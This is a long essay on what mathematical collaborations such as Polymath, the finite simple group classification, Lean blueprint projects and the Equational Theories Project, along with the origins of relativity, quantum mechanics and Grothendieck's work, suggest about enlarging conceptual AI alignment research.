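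Maynard's step mattered more to the subject than the size of his improvement suggests. The group cut Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000, and Maynard then cut the group's by a factor of about eight. But the group found it hard to lower the bound by combining its estimates from that summer with Maynard's new sieve, so the final 246 depended mostly on his idea.

The group does seem to have saved a lot of time on everything else. Tao thought that getting the bound down so far might have taken years if mathematicians had worked in the usual way, publishing many short papers. The group also discovered duplicated work quickly. When its members found the best possible version of a function in Zhang's sieve, somebody soon pointed out that other mathematicians had already done so. Economists' estimates of how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work come from fields in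 which people keep unfinished work to themselves, so an open project may waste less.

Some people worried at the start that such a prominent project would discourage others from working on the problem. Tao thought it hadn't, because many other papers on Zhang's result appeared in the following months. But Maynard had planned to avoid anything too close to the project so as not to compete with it, and he returned to his old idea only when he was looking back through his notes one day.

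### Projects that stalled

Other Polymath projects were much less successful. Polymath4 looked for a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance. Three participants published a modest partial result, but nobody beat the fastest known method. Polymath7 tackled the "hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles. The conjecture is roughly that if heat spreads through an insulated metal plate, the hottest and coldest points eventually lie on its edge. Participation was lively at first, but nobody could make the promising ideas work, and people gradually left. A mathematician later used some of the project's ideas in a separate paper.

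Polymath5 took on a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s. It says that in any endless list of +1s and −1s, you can reach a total as far from zero as you like by adding up equally spaced terms, such as every third one, if you choose the right spacing and stopping point. The project began in 2010 and had fizzled out by 2012. In 2015 Tao proved the conjecture in his own paper, using some of the group's arguments. Browne counts sixteen Polymath projects, of which only three led to published papers, though more generous counts find about six that did.

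Barany found that the early successors to Polymath1 succeeded or failed according to whether they kept enough people involved. Lost enthusiasm may not fully explain the failures, because people also leave when they run out of ideas, and the retrospective describes both in the stalled projects. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, attribute the failures to the lack of a necessary mathematical breakthrough rather than to the format.

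Mathematicians also had practical reasons not to join. Pace Nielsen, who joined the second phase of Polymath8 before getting tenure, didn't know whether colleagues would count him as an author. Maynard, who had no permanent post, thought a hiring committee might give him little credit. Several people were uncomfortable about making public mistakes that would stay online forever. Gowers told Browne that academic rewards don't encourage small contributions to big projects. He also said that a project usually needs somebody with a large online following to attract participants, which limits how many projects can run.

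A funder could fix some of this by paying people to take part and crediting them properly. That might have kept Polymath7 going longer, but it's far from clear that it would have produced the missing idea.

### Who contributed, and when

Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first detailed analysis of Polymath1 in 2011. They mapped which of the 1,228 comments referred to which others. They ranked the comments by importance to the final proof, using each comment's position in this network and a timeline of milestones that participants had compiled. They estimated each participant's seniority by counting citations to that person's earlier papers.

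Gowers and Tao wrote the most comments and some of the most important ones. But some people who wrote very few comments also had a large effect on the proof, and senior participants were no more influential than junior ones. This partly supports Gowers's hope that people could help without spending months on the problem. The sample is one project with 39 people, though, and nearly all of them knew a good deal of mathematics, so the result doesn't show that training is unimportant.

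The study found that almost everyone in the core group had joined very early. Latecomers had to read hundreds of comments in chronological order, many highly technical, before they could tell what remained to be done. About every hundred comments, Gowers or Tao summarised the discussion and turned loose suggestions into mathematical statements. According to Pease and colleagues, working in parallel succeeded on a large scale, with Gowers leading the attempt to prove the general theorem while Tao led exact calculations for small cases. Attempts to divide the work *within* each effort mostly failed, which is roughly what you would expect for a problem Gowers had chosen because it didn't split up naturally.

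Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied all the projects that had led to a peer-reviewed paper. They found that the number of posts grew faster than the number of contributors, and that the most active people wrote more when many occasional contributors were around. They conclude that occasional contributors make the core more productive. But an exciting development could equally explain the pattern by bringing in visitors and making the regulars write more, and more posts don't necessarily mean more progress. They also found that no one could predict who the main innovators would be, and that a single post by an occasional participant could send the work in a new direction, which seems more relevant to a search for rare insights.

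*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan et al., 2016) compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which many of the same people used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are hard, but everyone knows that a solution exists and that a talented teenager can find it. The groups solved each one within 48 hours. A few people accounted for a much larger share of the activity in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. The most natural explanation is that fewer people can contribute as a problem gets harder, but the research projects also lasted far longer, which gave casual participants more time to drop out.

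The same researchers tested whether breakthroughs could be recognised from the comments. They trained a computer model to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights, and asked graduate students in applied mathematics to do the same. The model did better than simple guessing rules, but it was considerably less accurate at this than at telling research comments from Olympiad comments, which it did correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The students did about as well as the best versions of the model. A comment's content was a better guide to whether it was a highlight than other participants' reactions to it.

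The students were trained in mathematics but not in the particular problem, and they struggled to spot comments that specialists later singled out. This matters for conceptual alignment, which is short of experienced readers. The field also has no agreed way of checking a result, so important contributions are probably even harder to recognise there.

### What the successful projects had in common

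Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT who joined Polymath8 from outside the specialism, listed four reasons it worked. The problem was famous, so it was easy to recruit people. It had a clear goal and a number that measured the group's progress. It split into more or less independent parts, so when one slowed down another might speed up. Tao could see the whole picture and was good at organising people.

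The visible score affected how people behaved. Tao had been working on another project that he expected to take months or years, whereas ten minutes on prime gaps might give him a new world record. Several participants called the work addictive. They could also check many kinds of progress almost immediately. A database recorded the narrowest known pattern for each k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code turned any improved estimate into a new bound.

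Checking the written proof took much longer. The first draft was 163 pages, and most participants hadn't mastered all of it. Emmanuel Kowalski, one of the four number theorists who had contributed the better treatment of the third type of error, checked it line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, though the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought the draft was unusually accurate, and warned that a similar paper written without somebody like Tao in charge might not be reliable. The later Equational Theories Project avoided the problem by having a computer check every proof. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* proposes combining open collaboration with machine-assisted checking.

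People disagree about how good the leader has to be. Tao told Aron that a project needs only someone willing to spend a fair amount of time and energy keeping the discussion coherent. Cranshaw thought that two Fields medallists had helped attract contributors, including graduate students who would not otherwise have had the chance to work with them. Polymath1 and Polymath8 both had famous leaders, so we can't tell from them who is right. Either way, leading a project took months of Tao's time.

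Some of Sutherland's conditions were less important than they might seem. Polymath1 succeeded without a numerical score or a problem that divided neatly, while Polymath4 fell short even though it had a precise goal and Tao co-wrote its paper. The participants in Polymath1 already knew the theorem was true, those in Polymath8 started from a working proof with obvious room for improvement, and the Olympiad problems had known solutions. In Polymath4, 5 and 7, by contrast, nobody knew whether the available ideas were good enough. There are too few projects to be sure, but the format seems to work best when somebody has already shown that the problem is within reach.

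Most of conceptual alignment lacks these advantages. Forty people discussing what it means for an AI system to have a goal would have no numerical score for judging whether a new definition was better than the last, and no proof to start from. A few of the field's questions would suit the format well. For example, Levine describes a precise problem about how long two programs must search for proofs before they can cooperate, and the length of the search would make a good score.

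### The case for thinking alone

Gowers's rule against private calculation may have prevented the kind of work that produces breakthroughs. Kloumann and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their study, noting that the rules encouraged people to post quickly and often, whereas researchers more typically think alone for long periods. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who took part, told Browne that showing half-baked ideas to the world "doesn't work for everybody". Kowalski found it hard to follow a free-for-all blog discussion for more than a few days.

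The projects' history gives this objection some support. Zhang's proof, Maynard's sieve and Tao's solution to the Erdős problem all came from individuals. If breakthroughs usually need long private thought, then attributing the stalled projects' failure to the lack of a breakthrough does little to defend the format.

Some evidence points the other way. According to Barany, participants treated the rule as a guiding principle and didn't follow it strictly. Prospect's *Go figure* contains the opposite argument, that an online discussion gives people time to reflect before they reply, which a conversation in a room does not. Tao began to arrive at Maynard's idea while leading the group, so taking part didn't stop him from thinking deeply. The group also found the trick that lowered the conditional bound from 12 to 8, after several weeks of frustration. It seems that the format rarely produced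 the first big idea but didn't prevent people from having ideas.

A more serious drawback may be that participants put other work aside. Tao shelved his longer project as Polymath8 took up more of his time, and Sutherland spent most of a summer on prime gaps and delayed other research. Mathematics has thousands of researchers and can easily spare a dozen for a year, but conceptual alignment has perhaps a hundred. A project that drew the best of them away from slow, uncertain problems towards quick improvements could delay ideas that the rest of the field is waiting for.

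## Proofs divided among dozens or hundreds of people

Polymath8 split the work on prime gaps among one or two dozen people. Other mathematical projects have involved fifty or a hundred, and their histories show better what somebody has to work out before that many people can help.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A cube can be rotated in 24 ways that leave it looking the same. Doing one of these rotations and then another has the same effect as a single one of the 24, and mathematicians call a collection that works like this a group. Just as a whole number breaks down into primes, any finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, which don't break down any further. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of three infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

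The proof is so long partly because it has to show that the list is complete. Ronald Solomon, who spent his career working on it, told Plus Magazine that no chemist would be embarrassed if somebody discovered a new element, but that a new simple group would embarrass a lot of mathematicians.

Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* traces the strategy to a 1954 talk in which Richard Brauer argued that mathematicians could identify a simple group from the structure of certain of its subgroups. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson gave the approach crucial support by proving that every finite simple group outside the simplest family has an even number of elements. Their 255-page proof cleared the way for the mass collaboration that followed, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University laid out a 16-step plan for the whole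 classification. Most mathematicians at the time thought it would take until after 2000, as Scientific American reported in 2015, but within four years the end was in sight. Gorenstein credited much of this progress to the speed and inventiveness of one contributor, Michael Aschbacher, and declared the proof finished in 1981.

Solomon describes the plan as a box divided into four smaller boxes. Most finite simple groups consist of square grids of numbers taken from a finite number system. You can sort them by whether that system has an odd or even number of elements, and by whether the grids are small or large. But somebody trying to prove the theorem starts with an unknown group and can't assume that it consists of grids, so the group theorists needed definitions of "small", "large", "odd" and "even" that made sense for any simple group. Their first definition of "even" was so strict that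 a single small irregularity put a group in the odd box and made extra work there. They later found a better definition.

The form of the argument also helped people work in parallel. It starts with the smallest simple group that could be missing from the list. Any simple group inside that one is smaller, so it must already be on the list. Someone working on one box could therefore assume the list was complete for smaller groups, even though nobody had finished the other boxes.

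When Timothy Gowers was choosing a problem for the first Polymath project, he mentioned the classification as an example of what he was *not* looking for. In a passage quoted in *Last Person Standing* (Corfield, 2009), he described one or two people directing it and handing out tasks to many others, who worked alone. The contributors weren't strangers, though. *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) stresses how much the project relied on face-to-face contact. It counts more than 100 mathematicians and 300 to 500 articles, totaling 5,000 to 10,000 pages. Other estimates go up to 15,000 pages.

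Journals checked the articles one at a time, and some articles relied on others that never appeared in print. An error in any one article could easily have removed a real group from the list. In *The Classification*, Ronan quotes a mathematician who knew of a colleague's "disproof" of the existence of the Rudvalis group, one of the 26 sporadic groups. People caught that mistake because they were convinced that the group existed. The mathematician worried that somebody might have disproved the existence of another real group that nobody had reason to believe in.

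The most serious gap concerned the quasithin groups, which belong in the small, even box. After Gorenstein's announcement, a problem emerged in an 800-page part of the argument. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith wrote a new proof of 1,221 pages, published in 2004. Solomon had predicted it for 2001 or 2002. In *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification"* (2018), he recalls that the mathematician Serge Lang telephoned to complain that you can't say a theorem will be proved until it has been. By 2004 mathematicians had been relying on the classification for more than twenty years. In an article from that year, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that almost none of the major pre-1980 problems in finite group theory were still open.

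Very few people understand the whole proof. Scientific American suggested in 2015 that there might be only four, the youngest aged 66, and Solomon doubted that anyone had read all of it. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began rewriting the proof in one place in 1982. They struggled to recruit younger mathematicians, many of whom considered the theorem finished and wanted to do something new. In 2018 Solomon hoped to complete the rewrite by 2023, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, still described it as a major undertaking. They used AI to translate major parts of the original proof into a form that a computer can check, which took about seven months and produced more than 994,000 lines of code. They had to deal with missing conditions in the published papers and with different definitions of the same thing.

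Apart from the gap, a hundred people finished in about nine years what most of their colleagues had expected to take nearly thirty. But a much smaller group has spent more than four decades putting the pieces together properly. If a theory of alignment were in this condition, a company would have trouble finding anyone who could say whether it applied to a particular AI system.

### How a blueprint lets strangers work together

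A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a special language, such as Lean. Its small core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. Writing proofs this way is slow, so people often divide the work using a blueprint, which is a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into small, precisely stated lemmas.

The usual proof that no fraction squares to 2 takes a fraction in lowest terms and shows that if its square were 2, its top and bottom would both be even, which contradicts its being in lowest terms. The proof relies on the lemma that if the square of a whole number is even, so is the number. One person can write the main proof assuming the lemma while a stranger proves the lemma. If the stranger's proof has a gap, Lean rejects it, so neither person has to check the other's work or know the other's qualifications.

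Lean allows this because the word "sorry" can stand in for a proof nobody has written yet. Blueprint software, first developed by Patrick Massot, tracks what is missing. Each entry in a blueprint has labels that link it to the Lean code and list the other entries it depends on, and the software uses these to draw a coloured chart of the whole proof. A newcomer can use the chart to find a lemma that nobody has proved. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) gives instructions for the software that include a separate label for entries that aren't yet clear enough for anyone to start on. Most of what conceptual alignment researchers could put into a blueprint today would need that label.

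The best-known project of this kind is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen that was meant to support a new foundation for parts of geometry and analysis. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) reports that Scholze suspected journal referees might not examine one crucial part closely enough, and challenged Lean users to verify it. He had also found the proof too complicated to hold in mind at once. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, advised by Scholze, finished the verification in July 2022 after roughly 18 months.

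In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), the project's leaders, Commelin and Topaz, explain how they divided the work. In one example, the group needs to know that certain objects form an "abelian category", which would make a large body of standard methods available. Someone states this in Lean and writes "sorry" in place of the proof, and everyone else can use the methods immediately. Someone then breaks the missing proof into one construction and five conditions, which different people can take on. Contributors don't have to remember, or even understand, how their piece fits into the whole. Partway through, the group had to replace one of its main definitions with a more general one, and Lean showed them which proofs no longer worked.

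Lean can't check whether a definition means what people think it means. The theorem was that certain quantities, written Ext, are all zero. If somebody had defined Ext so that it was *always* zero, Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of a worthless statement. The final theorem depended on several thousand definitions, most of them from Lean's standard library. Commelin and Topaz therefore published a short set of tests showing that the important definitions behaved as mathematicians expected, including a case in which Ext should not be zero.

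Checking can also take much longer than it did here. Verifying the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took eleven years and about 20 person-years of work, as Nie and colleagues report. In both projects, the people who wrote the blueprint already had a proof to divide. Conceptual alignment has very few proofs that anyone would want to verify on this scale, so it matters more whether the same tools can help a large group discover something new.

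### Twenty-two million questions

Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 partly to find out whether proofs could be divided among many people. The project dealt with whether one law implies another, for laws such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any way of combining two things to get a third. The commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), and a single example is enough to show this. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y. The order makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But averaging 0 and 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

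There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Asking whether each implies each of the others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. The project's participants had answered all of them, with proofs in Lean, by 14 April 2025. More than fifty people contributed, and *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 of them as authors.

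Computers did most of the work. About 13.9 million of the implications were false, and one example can refute many of them at once. For instance, a multiplication table that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications. A program checked all of the more than four billion tables with up to four elements in 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of those tables were enough to refute 13.6 million implications. Another 8.2 million implications were true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from these by simple rules (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). Automated theorem provers could quickly supply enough proofs to cover all the true implications, and people wrote very few by hand.

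The remaining false implications took more ingenuity to refute, and perhaps two dozen each needed their own elaborate construction. Participants often built a multiplication table one entry at a time. They started with a few entries that broke the second law, then filled in the rest by rules meant to keep the first law true and prevent later entries from clashing. Automated provers could test a proposed rule, but some of the most useful rules came from guesswork that participants couldn't fully automate. People checking these constructions by hand often missed awkward cases, which Lean or a theorem prover then exposed.

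The hardest case was showing that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) doesn't imply another law, number 817 on the list. The participants first decided which elements would be squares, meaning results of combining an element with itself. They then worked out the squares of the remaining elements and some of the mixed products, and left the most difficult part of the table until last. Finding the argument and putting it into Lean took several months. Several people wrote the final proof, which has just over 4,000 lines. In a variant of the project that considered only finite tables, one question and its mirror image were still open in December 2025.

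Nobody knew the proofs in advance, so the organisers could not write a blueprint for the whole project and used the list of unanswered questions instead. They posted tasks on a website that let only one person claim each task at a time. Software checked the finished proofs before a reviewer added them to the collection. In an earlier Lean project, Tao had kept track by hand of who had claimed each task. The claiming system presumably prevented much of the duplicated effort that economists worry about, although Bolan and colleagues developed part of the theory from scratch before realising that Lean's library already included it. They also regret starting with too few organisers. They compare the organisers' job to that of the senior scientists on a large experiment, who need to understand most of the project but spend much of their time managing it.

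Joining this project late was easier than joining Polymath1 late. A website showed which questions were still open, and one later contributor introduced a method that the first participants hadn't known about. The project also needed little advanced mathematics, so people without graduate training could take part.

Bolan and colleagues think it was important that the questions ranged in difficulty. An idea that failed on a hard question might still settle a few thousand easier ones, which showed that it was worth developing. They point out that mathematicians usually face a small number of extremely hard problems, where it's difficult to turn incomplete progress into a clean partial result. The question of what it means for an AI system to have a goal is much more like those hard problems.

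### A programme carried out by nine people

Roughly, the geometric Langlands conjecture is that two elaborate collections of objects associated with the same curved surface match exactly. A question about one can then be turned into a question about the other, which may be easier to answer. Mathematicians had been working on versions of this idea since at least the 1980s, and *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture III* (2024) cites a 1987 paper by Gérard Laumon.

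The eventual proof also followed a plan. Dima Arinkin, Dario Beraldo, Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and Nick Rozenblyum wrote notes for a 2014 workshop called "Towards the proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture", which *Langlands duality on the Beilinson-Drinfeld Grassmannian* (2023) cites. The following year, Gaitsgory published a 112-page outline for one of the simplest cases. The full proof appeared in five papers in 2024. According to the references in *Iwahori Fundamental Local Equivalence* (2026), nine people wrote them, including all five from 2014. Gaitsgory and Raskin co-wrote all five papers.

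So ten years after the workshop, the team had grown only from five to nine. One likely reason is that the plan relied on tools its authors were still building. *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture II* (2024) cites two volumes on the necessary geometry that Gaitsgory and Rozenblyum published in 2017, and a long series of papers by Raskin. A newcomer would have had to master much of this before proving anything useful, whereas somebody could start on the equational laws in an afternoon.

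Author lists can't show whether a larger team would have been faster, and they leave out the many other mathematicians whose results the proof uses. But the example suggests that a plan isn't enough to make use of a hundred people, because its steps may be too large, or too dependent on unfinished tools, to give to anyone outside the original group.

### What a plan has to contain

For a hundred people to help with a proof, each needs a statement to prove that won't change depending on the others' results. They must also be able to use each other's statements before anyone has proved them. Group theorists could do this by assuming the list of finite simple groups was complete for smaller groups, and Lean users can do it by writing "sorry" in place of a proof.

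Someone also has to show that the pieces together prove the result. Gorenstein's four categories covered every possible finite simple group, so once all four were finished, no unknown groups could remain. Forty interesting questions about AI goals come with no guarantee that they cover the whole problem, so a hundred researchers could answer all forty and still not know whether a particular system was safe to run.

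The plan doesn't have to include the methods. Tao's project began with a list of questions and no proofs, and Gorenstein's plan set out steps that nobody yet knew how to complete. This is encouraging for alignment, because somebody would only have to state the problem well enough, without first solving it, to make room for many more researchers.

The people who set up these projects were few and usually knew the subject extremely well. Scholze and Clausen supplied the liquid tensor proof, and Commelin and Topaz led the effort to divide it up. The Equational Theories Project comes closest to an exception, since its mathematics was fairly elementary and the idea came from a question on a public website. But Tao chose the problem because it would suit a large group of contributors.

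It can also take a long time before anyone can write the plan. Eighteen years passed between Brauer's talk and Gorenstein's 16 steps, twice as long as the mass collaboration that followed. During those years mathematicians proved the Feit-Thompson theorem and discovered many of the sporadic groups, and it's hard to see how Gorenstein could have written the plan without those results. Adding researchers to a field that has no plan may therefore be worthwhile if they produce partial results that help someone write one.

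For alignment, the greatest danger is probably a plan built on the wrong definition. If a team defined an aligned system as one that never acts against its user's wishes, a program that never does anything would satisfy the definition, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Commelin and Topaz could test their definitions because mathematicians already agreed on how Ext should behave. Alignment researchers could test theirs the same way, using the idle program or the rewired thermostat, but they have far fewer cases that everyone agrees on.

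Researchers could also borrow Tao's format. If they wrote down twenty proposed definitions of an agent in the same mathematical language, outsiders could work separately on the 380 questions about which definitions imply which others. The answers would show which disagreements were real and which were only about wording. They wouldn't show which definition was right, and somebody who understood the subject would still have to write the definitions.

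## Founding ideas and the people who had them

Soares argued that some research can't be hurried, citing Einstein's theory of gravity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. People usually draw three conclusions from such stories, each with different consequences for a funder. If founding ideas are rare, a funder should pay more people to look for them. If they take a minimum number of years, adding people can speed up the work only up to a point. If nobody else would have had the idea, finding a few particular people matters most. The same case can support one conclusion and undermine another.

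### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Einstein began to think about a new theory of gravity in 1907, while working at the Swiss patent office. According to Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*, he started on it in earnest only after leaving the office in 1909. He came to see gravity as part of the structure of space and time, so that an object under no other force follows the straightest possible path through curved space-time. He then needed equations for how matter curves space-time, and he wanted them to have the same form in any coordinates.

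Einstein didn't know the mathematics he needed for general relativity, so in 1912 he asked Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate who had become a professor of geometry. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, shows that Grossmann found a little-known calculus that two Italian mathematicians had published in 1901, extended it and wrote a new exposition of it. He also showed Einstein the Riemann tensor, a measure of curvature on which the final equations depend. That winter, Einstein wrote down the correct equations for weak gravity, but dropped them because they seemed to conflict with his other requirements. In 1913 the two men published a theory that had all the other elements of general relativity but the wrong equations.

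Einstein needed two more years to find the right equations, and he might have been quicker if he had listened to his friend Michele Besso. In August 1913 Besso warned him that the 1913 equations failed a test involving rotation. Einstein ignored the warning and discovered the same flaw in 1915. But Janssen and Renn argue that he learned how to interpret the right equations by working out the wrong theory in detail, with help from Grossmann, Besso and two younger physicists. In November 1915 Einstein showed that the new theory fully explained a long-standing discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. He could do this quickly because he and Besso had done nearly the same calculation in 1913. The work therefore didn't need all eight years, but it's hard to see how anyone could have done it in one.

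David Hilbert, one of the most famous mathematicians of the time, nearly found the equations of general relativity too. Einstein gave six lectures on his unfinished theory at Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and that autumn Hilbert tried to combine it with another physicist's theory of the electron. Hilbert presented his paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin, so historians long thought Hilbert had found them first. However, *The Relativity of Discovery* (Sauer, 1998) discusses printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December, which don't yet contain the equations in explicit form. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) reports that Hilbert also acknowledged Einstein's priority in handwriting on those proofs.

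Even so, Hilbert came very close within five months of the lectures. Once Einstein had turned a vague idea about gravity into a precise mathematical problem, at least one other person could nearly solve it. There's much less evidence that anybody else would have posed the problem. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argued that the only people who came near general relativity, Hilbert and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, were following Einstein's work. By contrast, Einstein himself thought special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

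Historians disagree about how much credit Einstein's helpers deserve. Renn's longer history presents relativity as a gradual reorganisation of inherited knowledge, a view that *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene* (2025) criticises. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023) concludes that the helpers mattered a great deal but that the basic framework was mostly Einstein's. On either account, one person pursued the question for eight years, and the right collaborator made a large difference. Soares guesses that a like-minded partner might double a leader's speed, which seems reasonable in Grossmann's case.

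### Quantum mechanics, 1925 to 1927

Physicists built quantum mechanics much faster, and several of them reached it at about the same time. In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who was 23, replaced the paths of electrons inside atoms with tables of numbers describing the light an atom gives off when it jumps between energy levels. Max Born recognised that these tables were matrices, and by the end of September he and Pascual Jordan had turned Heisenberg's idea into a systematic theory. Paul Dirac, who had seen Heisenberg's paper before publication, independently worked out much of the same theory in Cambridge that autumn.

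In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger submitted a paper that looked very different from Heisenberg's theory. He began with Louis de Broglie's suggestion that particles behave like waves, and wrote an equation for the waves that gave the correct energy levels for hydrogen. Wolfgang Pauli derived the same levels from Heisenberg's matrices at almost the same time, and within a few months Schrödinger had shown that the two theories were essentially equivalent. Born proposed that summer that the waves give the probabilities of different measurement results, and Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle in 1927.

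A few dozen people did most of this work, and they wrote to and visited each other constantly. According to Caltech, Schrödinger suggested publishing jointly with Einstein, whose ideas had partly inspired the wave equation, but Einstein declined because Schrödinger had done all the work. Heisenberg later said that a conversation with Einstein in April 1926 had laid the foundation for the uncertainty principle.

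This is strong evidence against the view that each founding idea depends on one irreplaceable person. Without Heisenberg, physicists would probably have had an equivalent theory within a year. The case also shows that founding ideas can arrive in weeks or months.

But physicists had been struggling with quantum theory since 1900. By 1925 they knew exactly where the older theory failed, and many of them had grown up with those failures, much as Soares's account would predict. They also had precise, undisputed measurements of the light from many kinds of atom, so they could test even a strange new theory. Conceptual alignment researchers have no such measurements for a theory of goals. If their field is where physics was in 1924, a few dozen more people could help enormously, but the same number of extra physicists in 1905 would probably have spent many years on the wrong theory.

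### Grothendieck and the people who worked on his programme

Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that equations describe. For example, x² + y² = 1 describes a circle. You can also solve the equation using only remainders after division by 5, which gives four solutions. In 1949 André Weil conjectured that the number of solutions in finite systems like this follows a pattern related to the shape that the same equations describe in ordinary geometry. Mathematicians had no theory at the time that could explain this connection.

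Alexander Grothendieck set out to build one in the late 1950s. His main step was to replace the shapes with much more general objects called schemes, which treat both kinds of solution in the same way. The vision was largely his, but he had a great deal of help carrying it out. Jean Dieudonné, an eminent mathematician 22 years older than Grothendieck, spent years writing up the foundations with him. They published about 1,800 pages between 1960 and 1967 and finished only four of the thirteen chapters they had planned. Meanwhile, Grothendieck ran a seminar near Paris in which students and visitors developed other parts of the programme. One visitor, Michael Artin, worked with him on the theory that finally connected Weil's counts to shapes.

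Soares had found that able alignment researchers pursue their own directions instead of joining someone else's. But Dieudonné, Artin and Pierre Deligne, a student who later won the Fields Medal, were among the most able mathematicians of their time, and all three spent years on Grothendieck's program. One likely reason is that his definitions were precise, so a newcomer could prove something about one piece and know that the result would fit with everyone else's.

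Grothendieck's case supports the idea that such work takes a minimum time better than the idea of a lone genius. He relied heavily on ideas from Jean-Pierre Serre, who had already brought important new tools into the subject, and other mathematicians in Paris were moving towards something like schemes. Even with this help, the work took more than a decade. Bernard Dwork proved the first of Weil's conjectures in 1960 by an unrelated method. Grothendieck was right about the general direction but wrong about how to finish. Deligne used his theory to prove the last conjecture in 1973, without the steps Grothendieck had expected to be necessary.

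### Thurston's two fields

Founders can also affect how many people are able to follow them. William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) compares two subjects he had transformed, one that researchers left and another that grew.

Thurston began by studying foliations as a graduate student. A foliation fills a space with layers, rather like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one establishing which spaces have a foliation, and he found new results faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising each other not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying it, and he soon moved on as well.

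Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on them. He thought they had stopped for two reasons. His papers assumed background that few readers had, and they contained cryptic remarks, such as that a certain quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also believed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for proving theorems.

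He later worked on three-dimensional spaces and proposed the geometrization conjecture, which is roughly that any such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard kinds of geometry. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class of spaces. By his account, no group of mathematicians was working towards either the conjecture or the proof, and the work went against 30 years of trends in the subject. Most specialists considered the kind of geometry he used an obscure side branch, and needed some time to understand what the conjecture meant.

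This time Thurston put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. They often wrote back that the notes were inspiring but that they had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts it was the other way round. Some parts took at least an hour to explain to anyone because, as he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community".

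Thurston explained definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he could already prove. This left other people room to earn credit, and some of them found new proofs of his theorem that led to further mathematics. By 1994 the subject was thriving. The drawback was that Thurston published less and lost touch with the field as it developed. He thought some of this was unavoidable, because you can't hand a research direction over to someone else while still thinking very hard about it yourself.

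This is one person's memory of two episodes, and three-dimensional spaces may have offered more to do. The larger community also didn't supply the final step, since Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003, working mostly alone and using a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced. But the comparison suggests that a field's leaders partly control how many people it can absorb. An alignment researcher who spends a year explaining a framework to outsiders may do more for the field than one who spends the year extending it.

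Thurston also noticed that mathematicians from the middle of the pack often become much more productive after proving an important theorem. He thought this was because they gain confidence, get more attention from colleagues, and have a new way of thinking that can usually solve more than one problem. If he was right, ability alone does not determine how many people can lead a research direction, because some people become leaders when an early success gives them the chance.

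### The ideas that nobody remembers

These cases are well known because they succeeded. Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life trying to unite gravity with electromagnetism, without success. Hilbert's 1915 paper was meant to explain the electron as well as gravity, but it didn't explain the electron. To estimate how rare founding ideas are, you would need to count everyone who spent years on a deep question and found nothing, and nobody has a list of those people.

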